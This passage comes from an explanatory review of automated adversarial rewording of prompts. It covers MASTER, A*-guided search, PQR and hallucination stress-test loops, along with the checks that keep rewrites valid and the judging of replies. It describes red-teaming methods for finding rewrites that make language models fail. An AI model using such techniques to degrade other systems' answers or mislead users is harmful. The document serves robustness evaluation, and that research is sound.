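Five of these conversations, or streams, run in parallel without sharing information. Each runs for up to three rounds, so a seed gets at most 15 rewrites. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-32B is both the rewriter and the verifier.

In one example, Marie buys a $12 chicken meal, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each. She pays $50, so she bought two boxes of pizza. The first rewrite only lists the purchases in a different order, and the model answers correctly (C). The second adds two bottles of water and a $2 discount, which don't cancel out, so the number of boxes is no longer a whole number (A). In the third, Marie picks up some water but returns it before paying, and the question includes an instruction to ignore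 it. The model answers five boxes instead of two (D).

The model did fail here, but Hou and colleagues' explanation, that it wrongly included the water, is incomplete. Its working shows that it made a bigger mistake by subtracting only the price of the water from $50 and leaving out the chicken, milk and apples. If including the water had been the only mistake, the model would have had $14.75 left for pizza and answered one box.

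### What the failure rate depends on

LLaMA-3-8B originally solved 76.42% of GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. MASTER found a failing rewrite for 192 of a sample of 300 solved problems, or 64%. Multiplying the original accuracy by one minus the failure rate gives the model's robust accuracy, its estimated accuracy after rewording:

76.42 × (1 − 0.64) = 27.51

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With ten streams of five rounds, the failure rate rose to 88%, which by the same formula leaves a robust accuracy of only 9.17%. The model was the same in both tests. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it, and the number needed to cause a failure may be a better measure. MASTER needed an average of 4.4 queries to find one for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 12.2 for LLaMA-3-8B. (Asking an unchanged question many times also produces some wrong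 answers, so the rewording isn't responsible for every failure.)

The number of attempts matters in comparisons with fixed rules too. GSM-Plus is a fixed set with eight variants of each GSM8K problem, some of which have new answers. Using only the variants that kept the original answer, it made LLaMA-3-8B fail on 48% of the sampled problems, compared with MASTER's 64%. But MASTER had up to 15 attempts. When Hou and colleagues equalised the attempts for two other models, GSM-Plus found more failures:

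| Target model | GSM-Plus (%) | MASTER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 96.70 | 94.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 84.00 | 61.67 |

Hou and colleagues point out that people helped to build GSM-Plus, whereas MASTER is automatic. The comparison may also be unfair to MASTER because of temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's replies. The target models were supposed to run at 0.6, but MASTER's two figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which used 0. If the researchers reused those figures, some of GSM-Plus's lead could come from the extra randomness. Even so, these results don't show that feedback finds more failures per attempt than a good set of rules.

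Larger models failed less often. With Qwen2.5-32B as the rewriter, the failure rate was 25.33% for Gemma 3 27B, 22.00% for Qwen2.5-32B and 27.33% for Qwen2.5-72B. Using GPT-4o as the rewriter raised these rates to 35.33%, 29.33% and 29.00%.

The hardest test used AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school maths competition, with GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of problems:

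| Target model | Solved at first | Failed when reworded | Test failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 26 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 24 | 12 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 9 | 60 |

The ranking of the last two models is uncertain because there were so few problems. The results suggest that rewording could make even strong reasoning models of 2025 fail. MASTER's other target models date from 2024 and early 2025, and it didn't test any leading model of late 2026.

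The loop also works outside maths. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model started with slightly higher accuracy than LLaMA-3-8B but had a failure rate of 66.33%, compared with 32.33% for LLaMA-3-8B. In another example, the seed question asks for the value of "x << 3" in Python when x is 1, which is 8. The rewrite adds a correct explanation of the operation, including that it multiplies x by a power of 2, and the target model then answers 16.

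### Guiding the search by distance

MASTER's verifier can only say whether a rewrite worked. Wang and Huang score rewrites that haven't worked yet, using an idea from A* (pronounced "A star"), a method for finding the shortest route through a network. A* repeatedly explores the point n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of getting there and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* is certain to find the shortest route. Nobody knows how many edits separate a question from a model's mistake, so Wang and Huang's search has no such guarantee. They describe it as inspired by A*.

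Their test has 128 commonsense questions, each with a gold answer and a plausible wrong answer for the search to aim at. The score for each rewrite can include three distances:

- Edit distance is the number of edits since the original, divided by the original's length. If 15 characters of a 60-character question have changed, it is 0.25.
- Centroid distance compares the rewrite's meaning with the average meaning of a group of paraphrases. The program represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how far apart the lists are.
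- Output distance compares the meaning of the target model's reply with that of the chosen wrong answer.

In the combined version, the score is a weighted sum of all three distances. The first two penalize rewrites that stray too far from the original, and the third rewards replies that move towards the wrong answer.

The search also selects how aggressively to rewrite. At level 1, a single rewriter makes small changes. At level 2, two rewriters each produce a version and a third model merges them. At level 3, several rewriters use techniques from each other's rewrites before a final merge. A repair step corrects rewrites whose meaning has drifted from the original.

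To choose a level, the search measures semantic dispersion, which is how much the current rewrites differ from one another:

dispersion = average distance of the rewrites from their shared centre

Wang and Huang expect rewrites to grow more alike as the search goes on, which they call semantic collapse. Their search therefore starts with cautious changes and becomes more aggressive as dispersion falls. A scheduler turns the dispersion d into a weight for each level of change, with level 1 the smallest. The linear scheduler uses d for level 1, 1 − |2d − 1| for level 2 and 1 − d for level 3. When d is 0.8, the weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the search makes level 1 changes 57% of the time. The softmax scheduler starts from the same weights but converts them into probabilities with an exponential formula. The quadratic scheduler uses fixed probabilities for the first few steps and squared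 weights after that.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which each version found a wrong answer within 20 attempts. The "Random" version still rewrites the question but compares it with a random point instead of the real centroid.

| Target model | Random | Output distance | Linear | Softmax | Quadratic | Always level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.0 | 27.3 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 41.4 |
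| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.1 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 73.4 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 46.1 | 44.5 | 60.9 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 59.4 |

For GPT-4.1, these percentages amount to about 23 questions with random guidance, 51 with the quadratic scheduler and 53 with constant aggressive rewriting. The distances had less effect than the change in rewriting. With output distance, GPT-4o failed only about three more questions than with random guidance, and LLaMA2-13B failed two fewer, although the paper says that guidance consistently beats random. Level 3 rewrites are also harder to read, so some of the extra failures may be due to wording that would confuse people too.

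The paper's case for scheduling is that constant aggressive rewriting requires more calls to language models. At 20 attempts against GPT-4.1, it needed 538 calls, compared with 466 for the quadratic scheduler. But after 15 attempts it had already reached a 40.6% success rate with 418 calls, a better result than the quadratic scheduler's with fewer calls. With GPT-4o, which approach does better depends on the budget. The clearest evidence for scheduling comes from the two open models, where the softmax scheduler beat constant aggressive rewriting by 11 and 16 points. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's appendix that constant aggressive rewriting had the highest success rate on every model.

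Small differences between settings are probably noise. Wang and Huang tried 27 combinations of weights for the three distances, and the success rate ranged from 13.3% to 33.6%. The best combination gave all three a weight of 1, and either halving or doubling the centroid weight cut the rate to 15.6%. A real optimum could be that narrow, but with 128 questions and 27 combinations, luck is at least as likely an explanation.

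Wang and Huang deliberately left out reasoning models, and their targets range from LLaMA2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which date from 2023, to GPT-4.1, from 2025. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, included a somewhat newer model, GPT-5-mini. They gave ten models a passage and a question about it, then adapted several loops and searches to reword only the question. In their feedback loop, the score of a rewrite is

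reward = number of signs of hallucination − λ × (1 if the meaning has changed, otherwise 0)

The judge looks for five signs, and λ is large. If λ were 10, a rewrite that produced all five signs but changed the meaning would score −5, worse than one that did nothing. Even with a strict check that the original and reworded questions implied each other, Sharma and colleagues found that rewording reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the passage by up to 50%.

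### Does the theory hold up?

Wang and Huang present semantic collapse as a mathematical result:

next dispersion ≤ L × current dispersion + Kδ

L is a number below 1, and Kδ limits the effect of the random changes in each new rewrite. If L is 0.8 and Kδ is 0.02, a dispersion of 0.5 can be at most 0.42 after one step, and this upper limit falls toward 0.1 with more steps.

However, the proof assumes that every rewrite moves closer to the centre at each step, by at least the factor L. This is already semantic collapse, so the theorem mostly restates its assumption. The paper also derives a lower limit on dispersion, which doesn't follow because the inequality only gives an upper limit.

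The better evidence that collapse holds a search back is that measured dispersion fell during the searches. But it fell faster with scheduling than without, and the scheduled searches were more successful. If collapse were the obstacle, scheduling should have slowed it. Perhaps the rewrites converge because the search has found something that works.

A second proof, about level 3, assumes that a merged rewrite keeps every confusing feature of the earlier ones and adds at least one more. It would follow that merging never makes an error less likely, since adding ways to fail can't reduce the chance of at least one failure. But nothing ensures that a merge keeps every feature. Suppose one rewrite plays on two meanings of "change" and another describes the coins in the driver's tray in detail. In the merged question, the description of the coins may make the meaning of "change" obvious. The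 merge instructions also tell the model to avoid repetition, which may lead it to cut some of the confusing features.

A more basic problem is that the quadratic scheduler's printed formula reverses the stated plan. It gives level 1 a weight of (1 − d)² and level 3 a weight of d², where d is now dispersion rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When d is 0.8, level 3 gets 59% of the total weight and level 1 gets 4%, so the search is most aggressive when the rewrites are most varied. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the scheduler that worked best on the commercial models went against the theory. The success rates are still useful as measurements, but they can't confirm the theory.

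### Do hints help the rewriter?

In MASTER, the rewriter generates its own rewriting methods. Hou and colleagues also tried giving it 14 principles, though the paper lists only 11, including spelling errors, synonyms and extra information. The failure rate for LLaMA-3-8B fell from 64.00% to 56.33% with the full list, and to 60.00% when each stream received five randomly chosen principles. The rate also fell slightly for Gemma-2-2B, and it did not rise for any of the three models tested.

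Some of these principles may waste attempts. Two of them, introducing contradictions and adding false information, could easily change the problem, and the verifier should then reject the rewrite. Each seed gets only 15 attempts, so even a few rejections matter.

Wang and Huang found a much larger but inconsistent effect. Their hints came from an automatic analysis that labels the techniques in successful rewrites. Averaged across models, the success rate at 20 attempts was 28.9% with no hints, 62.9% with one, 31.8% with five and 43.4% with ten. Wang and Huang suggest that several hints overlap and interfere with each other. That would explain the drop from one to five, but not the rise from five to ten.

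Hou and colleagues wrote general hints by hand, while Wang and Huang used techniques from rewrites that had already worked. If those rewrites came from the same 128 questions, the single hint may have given the rewriter part of the answer. A fairer test would use hints taken from a different set of questions and compare several single hints, because the 62.9% could reflect one unusually good hint. For now, a tester could reasonably try one specific hint at a time and has little reason to supply a long list.

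### Finding realistic and varied failures

A search that rewards only failure can produce strange questions or repeat the same trick many times. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *PQR*, which tested a shopping assistant built on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Their method rewrites individual questions with typos, synonyms, paraphrases and different shopper personalities. It also revises the instructions for writing questions, using feedback on what made the assistant fail and what sounded unnatural. Each revision branches three ways, towards tricks that have worked, different tricks, and kinds of failure that the search has rarely found.

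The table compares PQR with four other methods, all using GPT-5-mini to write the questions. Three people who work in online retail rated realism from 1 to 3. The last column shows how varied the vocabulary is.

| Method | Unhelpful replies (%) | Realism | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQR | 56.32 | 2.50 | 92.40 |
| GEPA | 45.60 | 2.24 | 50.33 |
| ACE | 39.58 | 1.66 | 80.68 |
| TAP | 33.38 | 1.55 | 197.02 |
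| PAIR | 31.57 | 1.51 | 159.95 |
| Real shoppers | – | 2.69 | 88.90 |

PQR's questions were closest to those of real shoppers in realism and vocabulary, and used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) per question. TAP and PAIR, which rewrite individual questions, produced questions that sounded artificial and had a much more varied vocabulary than real shoppers' questions. PQR's lead in drawing unhelpful replies was smaller when Gemma 3 27B wrote the questions, with rates of 48.11% for PQR and 44.92% for ACE.

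But an unhelpful reply isn't necessarily a mistake. Under Lu and colleagues' guidelines, replying that a chair's weight capacity "is not specified" is unhelpful because it offers no alternative source. One set of revised instructions from the search calls for questions about a detail that is likely to be missing. The assistant probably couldn't know the answers, so such questions make a poor reply more likely without showing that it misunderstood anything. There is also no figure for how often real shoppers got unhelpful replies, so the 56.32% can't be compared with an everyday rate.

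Lu and colleagues trace one failure from start to finish. The starting question is how many audio inputs a television has. The revised instructions change this to "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" The rewriting stage then produces "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant replies that there are two audio inputs and ignores the connector. The middle version is a realistic question with two parts. The final version omits the "and" and misspells two words, and a human shop assistant might well answer it the same way.

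*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to find questions that make a model produce claims its source text doesn't support. The loop starts with 500 questions on ten topics, each with a source text. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for hallucination and explains the score, and an editor uses the explanation to revise the question. From the second round, the target model also receives the criticism of its last reply and an instruction to hallucinate less. The loop keeps the question that produced the highest score.

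Lee and colleagues ran the loop twice on each seed with Mistral-7B as the target, once to elicit added claims that the source doesn't support (extrinsic hallucination) and once to elicit errors of interpretation or reasoning (intrinsic hallucination). The final reply counted as a strong hallucination in 77.2% of the extrinsic runs and 74.2% of the intrinsic runs. The first revision raised the average score by 24.65 points, and later ones added another 28.77. Some of the later gain is a selection effect, because the highest of several variable scores tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the questions don't get better.

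Many of the revised questions ask for additions that the judge then penalises. One tells the model to summarise a news story and "add any relevant details that you think are important", so a model that adds details is following instructions. An expert checked 50 of the questions and found that 43 were still answerable from the source, but only 35 of those 43 also avoided asking for anything beyond it. Lee and colleagues then used a model to select 219 questions that passed stricter checks. The replies to 89 of them, or 41%, still contained unsupported claims, which is a more convincing result than the 58% for replies overall.

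Successful revisions on the same topic shared little wording, but two techniques dominated: cutting context and removing warnings against unsupported claims. When Lee and colleagues gave the editor 100 new passages and no feedback, it still cut context in 83.5% of its revisions and removed warnings in 79.5%. Of these 200 one-off revisions, 77 (38.5%) led to a score of at least 80, compared with 75.6% with the full loop. The comparison is rough because the seeds were different, but feedback seems to have helped the editor apply its existing techniques more than it led to new ones.

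### Do the same rewrites fool other models?

Hou and colleagues took the rewrites that had made one model fail and gave them to three others. Each row in this table is for the model that first failed, and the figures are the percentage of its rewrites that also made the other model fail.

| Found on | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | LLaMA-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | – | 31.56 | 21.63 | 17.73 |
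| Gemma-2-2B | 68.09 | – | 33.62 | 27.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.42 | 59.30 | – | 41.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 72.97 | 61.62 | 40.00 | – |

Rewrites that make a stronger model fail usually make a weaker one fail too, but the reverse is much less common. Hou and colleagues conclude that stronger models expose more fundamental difficulties. However, part of the pattern arises because weak models get many problems wrong anyway. LLaMA-3.2-1B fails about 55% of ordinary GSM8K problems, so its 73% failure rate on another model's rewrites is less striking than it looks. The DeepSeek model failed 17.73% of the rewrites found on LLaMA-3.2-1B and about 17% of ordinary problems, so those rewrites may have had little effect on it.

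The same rewrite can also cause different models to make different mistakes. In a problem about buying 16 glasses, where every second glass costs 60% of the full price, the rewriter added a $10 vase and told the reader to ignore it. LLaMA-3-8B found the right total, $64, but then added the price of the vase. The DeepSeek model misread the discount, which had nothing to do with the vase, and made each glass cheaper than the one before.

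Lee and colleagues found that models with similar overall results can fail on different questions. They gave 200 questions developed on Mistral-7B to five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B itself. Between 107 and 114 of the questions led to a score of at least 80 on each model, so all five seemed about equally vulnerable. But a question's score on one model was barely related to its score on another, with correlations between pairs of models of only 0.04 to 0.19. Just 20 questions reached 80 on all five models, compared with about 11 expected if the failures were unrelated.

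Unstable scores could explain some of this. During the original search, about three-quarters of Mistral-7B's final replies scored at least 80. When it answered the 200 saved questions again without the earlier feedback, only 107 replies scored that high. If a model's scores vary that much between attempts, the correlation between two models will be low even if they share the same weaknesses. A comparison of Mistral-7B with itself, on the same questions asked twice, is missing. These models are also old, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems.

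### Training on the failures

A tester can also use failing rewrites as training data. Hou and colleagues ran MASTER on problems from GSM8K's training set and had Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to the rewrites. They kept 3,678 correct solutions and trained LLaMA-3-8B on them. Its test failure rate fell from 64.00% to 50.67%. Training the model to prefer better answers to worse ones instead reduced the rate only to 59.67%.

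MASTER still made the trained model fail on about half of the problems it could solve, and the test used the same kind of problem and the same loop as the training. The training solutions also came from a larger model, so LLaMA-3-8B may have improved simply by learning from better solutions. Training another copy on 3,678 ordinary problems, with solutions from the same larger model, would show how much the rewrites contributed.

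## Keeping rewritten prompts readable and true to their meaning

A rewrite that makes a model fail is useful only if it is still a fair question. Four constraints decide this:

- The gold answer stays the same, or changes in the way the tester intended.
- The rewrite keeps all the information needed to reach that answer.
- A person can read it easily.
- It sounds like something a real user would write.

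Each rewrite in this table mainly breaks one of them.

| Constraint broken | Rewrite of the bus question |
|---|---|
| Gold answer | "I have a £20 note and the bus fare is £8. How much change should I get?" |
| Needed information | "I'm paying my bus fare with a £20 note. How much change should I get?" |
| Readability | "What sum, the fare being £3 and the note by me tendered £20, ought I in change to get?" |
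| Naturalness | "Compute the change due on one £3 bus fare given one £20 note." |

Readability and naturalness can pull in opposite directions. "bus 3 quid, only got a 20, change??" is untidy, but people do write like that.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a different list of rules for attacks on older language systems. An altered text must keep its meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level and not look suspicious, according to the summary in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Two of those rules suit prompt rewriting badly, because real users make grammatical errors and a faithful rewrite may share few words with the seed question.

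### What automatic measures miss

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much of the text changed | Whether the change matters |
| Embedding similarity | Shared topic and wording | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Perplexity | How predictable the wording is to a language model | Whether people write that way |
| Readability formula | Length of words and sentences | Word order, logic and ambiguity |
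| Model-rated naturalness | Tone and phrasing | Possibly, the model's own taste for model-written text |

Changing £3 to £8 in the seed question alters one of its 71 characters, an edit distance of 0.014, and the answer drops from £17 to £12. A complete rewording can have a much larger edit distance but keep the same answer. Edit distance is still useful for detecting when a rewriter has barely changed the question.

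Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose the bus question begins with "The driver gives change", and the rewriter inserts one word to make it "The driver never gives change". That word changes the gold answer from £17 to nothing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports similarity scores for edits to a long sentence about Fulbright grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98, so a tester who accepted everything above 0.95 would have accepted the contradiction.

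A common explanation is that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) supports this. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) suggests that word overlap is a bigger part of the problem. In all 180 comparisons, a small edit that reversed a text's meaning moved its embedding less than a faithful restatement did. But the reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and the restatements only 6%. With overlap controlled, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. So embeddings do reflect negation, but shared words can outweigh it. Either way, a similarity threshold strict enough to stop reversals will also reject many good rewrites.

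Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over all tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. Testers sometimes treat low perplexity as a sign of natural writing. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, found a problem with this when they asked 12 people to reword 600 questions. The human versions kept most of the meaning but were much less predictable to the model than the originals. One began "Who was born first director of", which is ungrammatical but believable. A strict perplexity filter would remove exactly this kind of writing. The annotators were also language researchers who could see the original question and its answer, so ordinary users' messages may be messier still.

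The best-known readability formula is Flesch Reading Ease, where a higher score means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Scrambling the words within a sentence leaves the score unchanged, so the formula can't detect nonsense. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues used it to make questions harder to read. They told GPT-5-mini to aim for a score below 60, an embedding similarity above 0.7 and a length within 10% of the original. A question about a film director's child became "By whom is the progeny of the director of Mukhyamantri (1996 Film) constituted?" This rewrite suits a study of hard-to-read questions but would fail a test that required readable, natural ones. These numbers were only targets in the instructions, and a language model can't reliably calculate such scores as it writes.

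Having a model rate naturalness avoids these crude counts, but the ratings depend on the model's preferences. The closest evidence comes from *Brittlebench*, where GPT-4o rated the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5. Its rating matched the rounded average of three people's ratings 83.3% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.447. Matching was fairly easy because about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues cite research showing that models favour their own text. A tester can check for this by mixing real users' questions in with the rewrites. If the model rates the real questions as less natural, its ratings are no use for filtering the rewrites.

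### Anchors and repair

Wang and Huang try to prevent drift during rewriting. Before the search starts, a model extracts three "anchors" from the seed question: its key subject, main action and intent. For the bus question, these might be the passenger's change, paying the fare, and finding out how much money comes back. Every rewriting prompt includes the anchors, and at the stronger levels it instructs the model to keep them while making the question more ambiguous and indirect.

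If a rewrite still drifts, the model is given a repair prompt with the original, the rewrite, and a note that the intent has drifted. The model is then instructed to restore the original meaning while keeping the new structure and style. Suppose the rewriter produces "With a twenty in hand and a £3 ride ahead, is the bus worth it?" A repair might replace "is the bus worth it?" with "what comes back to me?"

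The anchors omit many details that can change an answer. A rewriter could change £3 to £8, or write that the driver never gives change, and still keep the same subject, action and intent. Adding numbers, negations and conditions to the anchors would be an easy improvement.

Wang and Huang report no human check of the rewrites, so it isn't clear how well the repairs work. Keeping the meaning consistent added only about 1% to 2% to the number of model calls, so either the rewrites rarely changed the meaning or the system rarely detected the changes. Having people check a sample of the rewrites would show which. If changes went undetected, some of the failures counted in the success rates may be correct answers to altered questions.

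### What happens when someone checks

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if it keeps the gold answer and the information needed to reach it, even if the style or formality changes. They had GPT-5 check 100 items for each combination of benchmark and edit. The detailed results cover six benchmarks and the four riskiest edits (typos, deleting common words, merging words and splitting words), or 2,400 items. GPT-5 rejected five of them, a pass rate of 99.8%. The errors involved words and symbols that a question's logic depends on. For example, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous.

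Three expert annotators also checked 35 items for each of the same combinations. Their raw agreement was 89.2%, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.833. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0% of items. If GPT-5 passed nearly everything in this sample too, the annotators must have rejected about 6% of it. The sample may have contained some deliberately bad items, as the paraphrase sample did. If it didn't, the true error rate for these edits is probably closer to 6% than to the 0.2% implied by GPT-5's 99.8% pass rate.

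The next table shows how some of the edits changed average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percentage points. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.28 | −9.32 | −9.32 |
| Deleting common words | −4.56 | −8.34 | −6.15 |
| Splitting words | −1.90 | −3.55 | −6.28 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.19 | −3.68 | −1.10 |
| New vocabulary | −0.08 | −4.83 | +2.73 |
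| New sentence structure | −0.38 | −5.66 | +1.78 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.07 | −4.55 | +3.23 |

Clean paraphrases did little harm to Claude's and Llama's scores or even raised them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrase may standardise the language and make a question easier. GPT-5 lost several points even when the only change was spaces around punctuation. Familiarity with the benchmarks' exact wording could explain the drop, though the study doesn't test this.

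Each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. The annotators judged whether a question was still answerable, so the check covers the gold answer and the needed information, but not whether the question was easy to read or sounded like a real message.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool with 68 edits in 11 families, from curly quotation marks to full paraphrases. To check the edits, Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. Tran also measured edit distance, since a verdict of "same" means little if the text has hardly changed. The model judged the meaning to be the same in 100% of pairs for formatting, padding and standardising edits (such as expanding abbreviations), and in 74% for word-level edits. The average was 67% for all edits meant to preserve meaning and 15% for a control group of edits that change the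 content, so the model could at least tell the two groups apart.

However, the check used only six short input texts, and Tran reports no human review. In one published example, the verifier accepted, apparently wrongly, a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning as "What is the capital of France". In other cases it was too strict. It gave low scores to edits that put an emotional plea before the question because it treated the plea as a change of message, although the answer is still Paris. Checking whether the gold answer has changed, as Romanou and colleagues do, would avoid this second error.

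For *How You Ask Matters*, two of the co-authors checked whether 100 machine-made rewrites applied the intended change and kept the original meaning. One passed 96% of them and the other 98%. These are good results, but with a sample of 100, a score of 96% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The sample also included only about 17 of each of the six kinds of rewrite, so a high error rate in one kind could easily have gone unnoticed. Even at the measured rates, a set of 18,000 rewrites like theirs would contain between 360 and 720 faulty ones.

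Outside reviewers can be much harder to satisfy. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make small edits to existing test items and had four crowdworkers check each one. Of the edits that made the style casual, 93% passed, compared with only 59% of those that swapped who did what to whom and 50% of those that replaced a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix. These edits were more demanding than most paraphrases, so the gap isn't all due to the reviewers.

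The crowdworkers then relabelled the edited items. Negation changed the correct label in 53% of items about sentiment, 49% of those about what a pronoun refers to and 41% of those about contradictions in dialogue. A tester who adds "not" therefore has to work out the correct label for each item, because it may or may not have changed.

### More failures, but more of them invalid

Stronger rewriting tends to find more failures, partly because it more often makes the question ungrammatical or changes its meaning. The clearest evidence comes from an older study by Morris and colleagues, which found that 38% of altered texts contained new grammatical errors and that many no longer meant the same as the original. When they used human judgements to set stricter thresholds for meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Some of the lost successes may have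 been valid, because the meaning check relied on embedding similarity, which also rejects some faithful rewrites.

Newer work shows the same pattern. In Roh and colleagues' coding study, the stories kept far more of the original logic than the added constraints did. Wang and Huang found that guiding the search only by the target model's output raised the success rate on commercial models but made similarity to the original fall more sharply. It also needed over twice as much extra model use for repairs as random guidance did. They report a success-rate gain of 9.6 percentage points in their summary, but the gains in their detailed results for the three commercial models average only about 5.

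A small share of invalid rewrites can produce a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rewrites are invalid, a pass rate of 96%. The target model gets 5% of the 960 valid ones wrong, which is 48 failures. On the 40 invalid ones, it gives reasonable answers to the altered questions, but the judge marks 30 of those answers wrong. The tester has 78 apparent failures, and 38% of them are false. That percentage rises with a stronger target model, because real failures become rarer while the number of invalid rewrites stays the same.

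Aggressive rewriting may still be worthwhile. If a cautious rewriter produces 10 failures, 9 of them valid, and an aggressive one produces 30, 12 of them valid, the aggressive one finds more real weaknesses but requires three times as much checking. That may suit someone collecting examples to study, but someone comparing models' failure rates should prefer the cautious rewriter, because any invalid failures that slip through will distort the comparison.

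Natural rewrites can also cause many failures. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues tested a system in which the model QwQ-32B decides when to search for documents. On one set of multi-step questions, the system's accuracy fell from 59.2% with the original wording to 43.4% with the human rewrites and 45.8% with spelling errors. Some of that loss came from searches that found the wrong documents, so not all of it reflects how well the model understood the question.

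### An acceptance procedure

A tester can combine these checks as follows. The similarity and readability limits come from *How You Ask Matters*, and the other numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Before rewriting, list every number, unit, negation, comparison and condition that affects the answer. Decide whether the answer should change, and write down the gold answer.
2. Compare each rewrite with the list automatically. Send it to a person if an item has changed or disappeared, if a new number has appeared, if embedding similarity is below 0.7 or if the Flesch score is below 60. Don't accept a rewrite just because its similarity is high.
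3. Give the rewrite to three models other than the rewriter and the target, without the seed question or the gold answer. (SaliTrap also uses three checkers.) If all three reach the gold answer, accept the rewrite for testing. If they don't, send it to a person.
4. Have two people who haven't seen the seed question answer the rewrite, then rate how easy it is to read and how natural it sounds, each from 1 to 5. Accept it if both reach the gold answer and each rating averages at least 4. A third person settles disagreements.
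5. After the test, have people check every rewrite that made the target model fail, or a random 100 for each technique if there are too many. Check another 50 that the model answered correctly. If fewer than 95% of the sampled failures are valid, check all the failures from that technique or improve the rewriter and start again.

In step 3, the tester shouldn't automatically reject a rewrite because one of the models answers it incorrectly. Wording that causes the target to fail may also cause these models to fail, so rejecting those rewrites would remove the failures the tester wants to find.

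People can fall for trap questions too. If a reader answers £17 to the question about the photograph of a £20 note, the tester should reveal the gold answer and ask whether it is fair. If the reader says "Oh, of course", the trap is valid and they missed it, but if they still think £17 is a reasonable answer, the question is probably badly worded.

The sample in step 5 includes correct answers because an invalid rewrite can also hide a failure. If the rewriter accidentally changes the fare to £8 and the model still answers £17, the judge will mark the answer correct. Because the tester checks only 100 failures, up to about 3% of the rest could be invalid even if all 100 are valid.

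## Judging answers and ruling out false failures

Once a rewrite has passed the acceptance checks, a program can judge the target model's reply if the question has only one right answer. If the model should challenge a premise, the judge needs a graded scale. People then review the disputed cases.

### Labelling answers

Exact matching gives the same verdict every time, but the program must first find the answer in the reply. One common rule takes the last number. In "You should get £17 back from your £20 note", it would take 20 instead of the correct answer, 17, and record a failure. Hou and colleagues tested this rule and a language model against human labels on 400 answers to unaltered problems. The rule recognised 93.4% of the correct answers and the language model 95.6%. The rule accepted fewer wrong answers (0.8% against 2.4%), but in a search for failures, missing a correct answer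 does more harm because it creates a false failure.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models the same benchmark questions with 12 versions of the instructions. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a fixed rule counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. On maths problems, though, a fixed-rule program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

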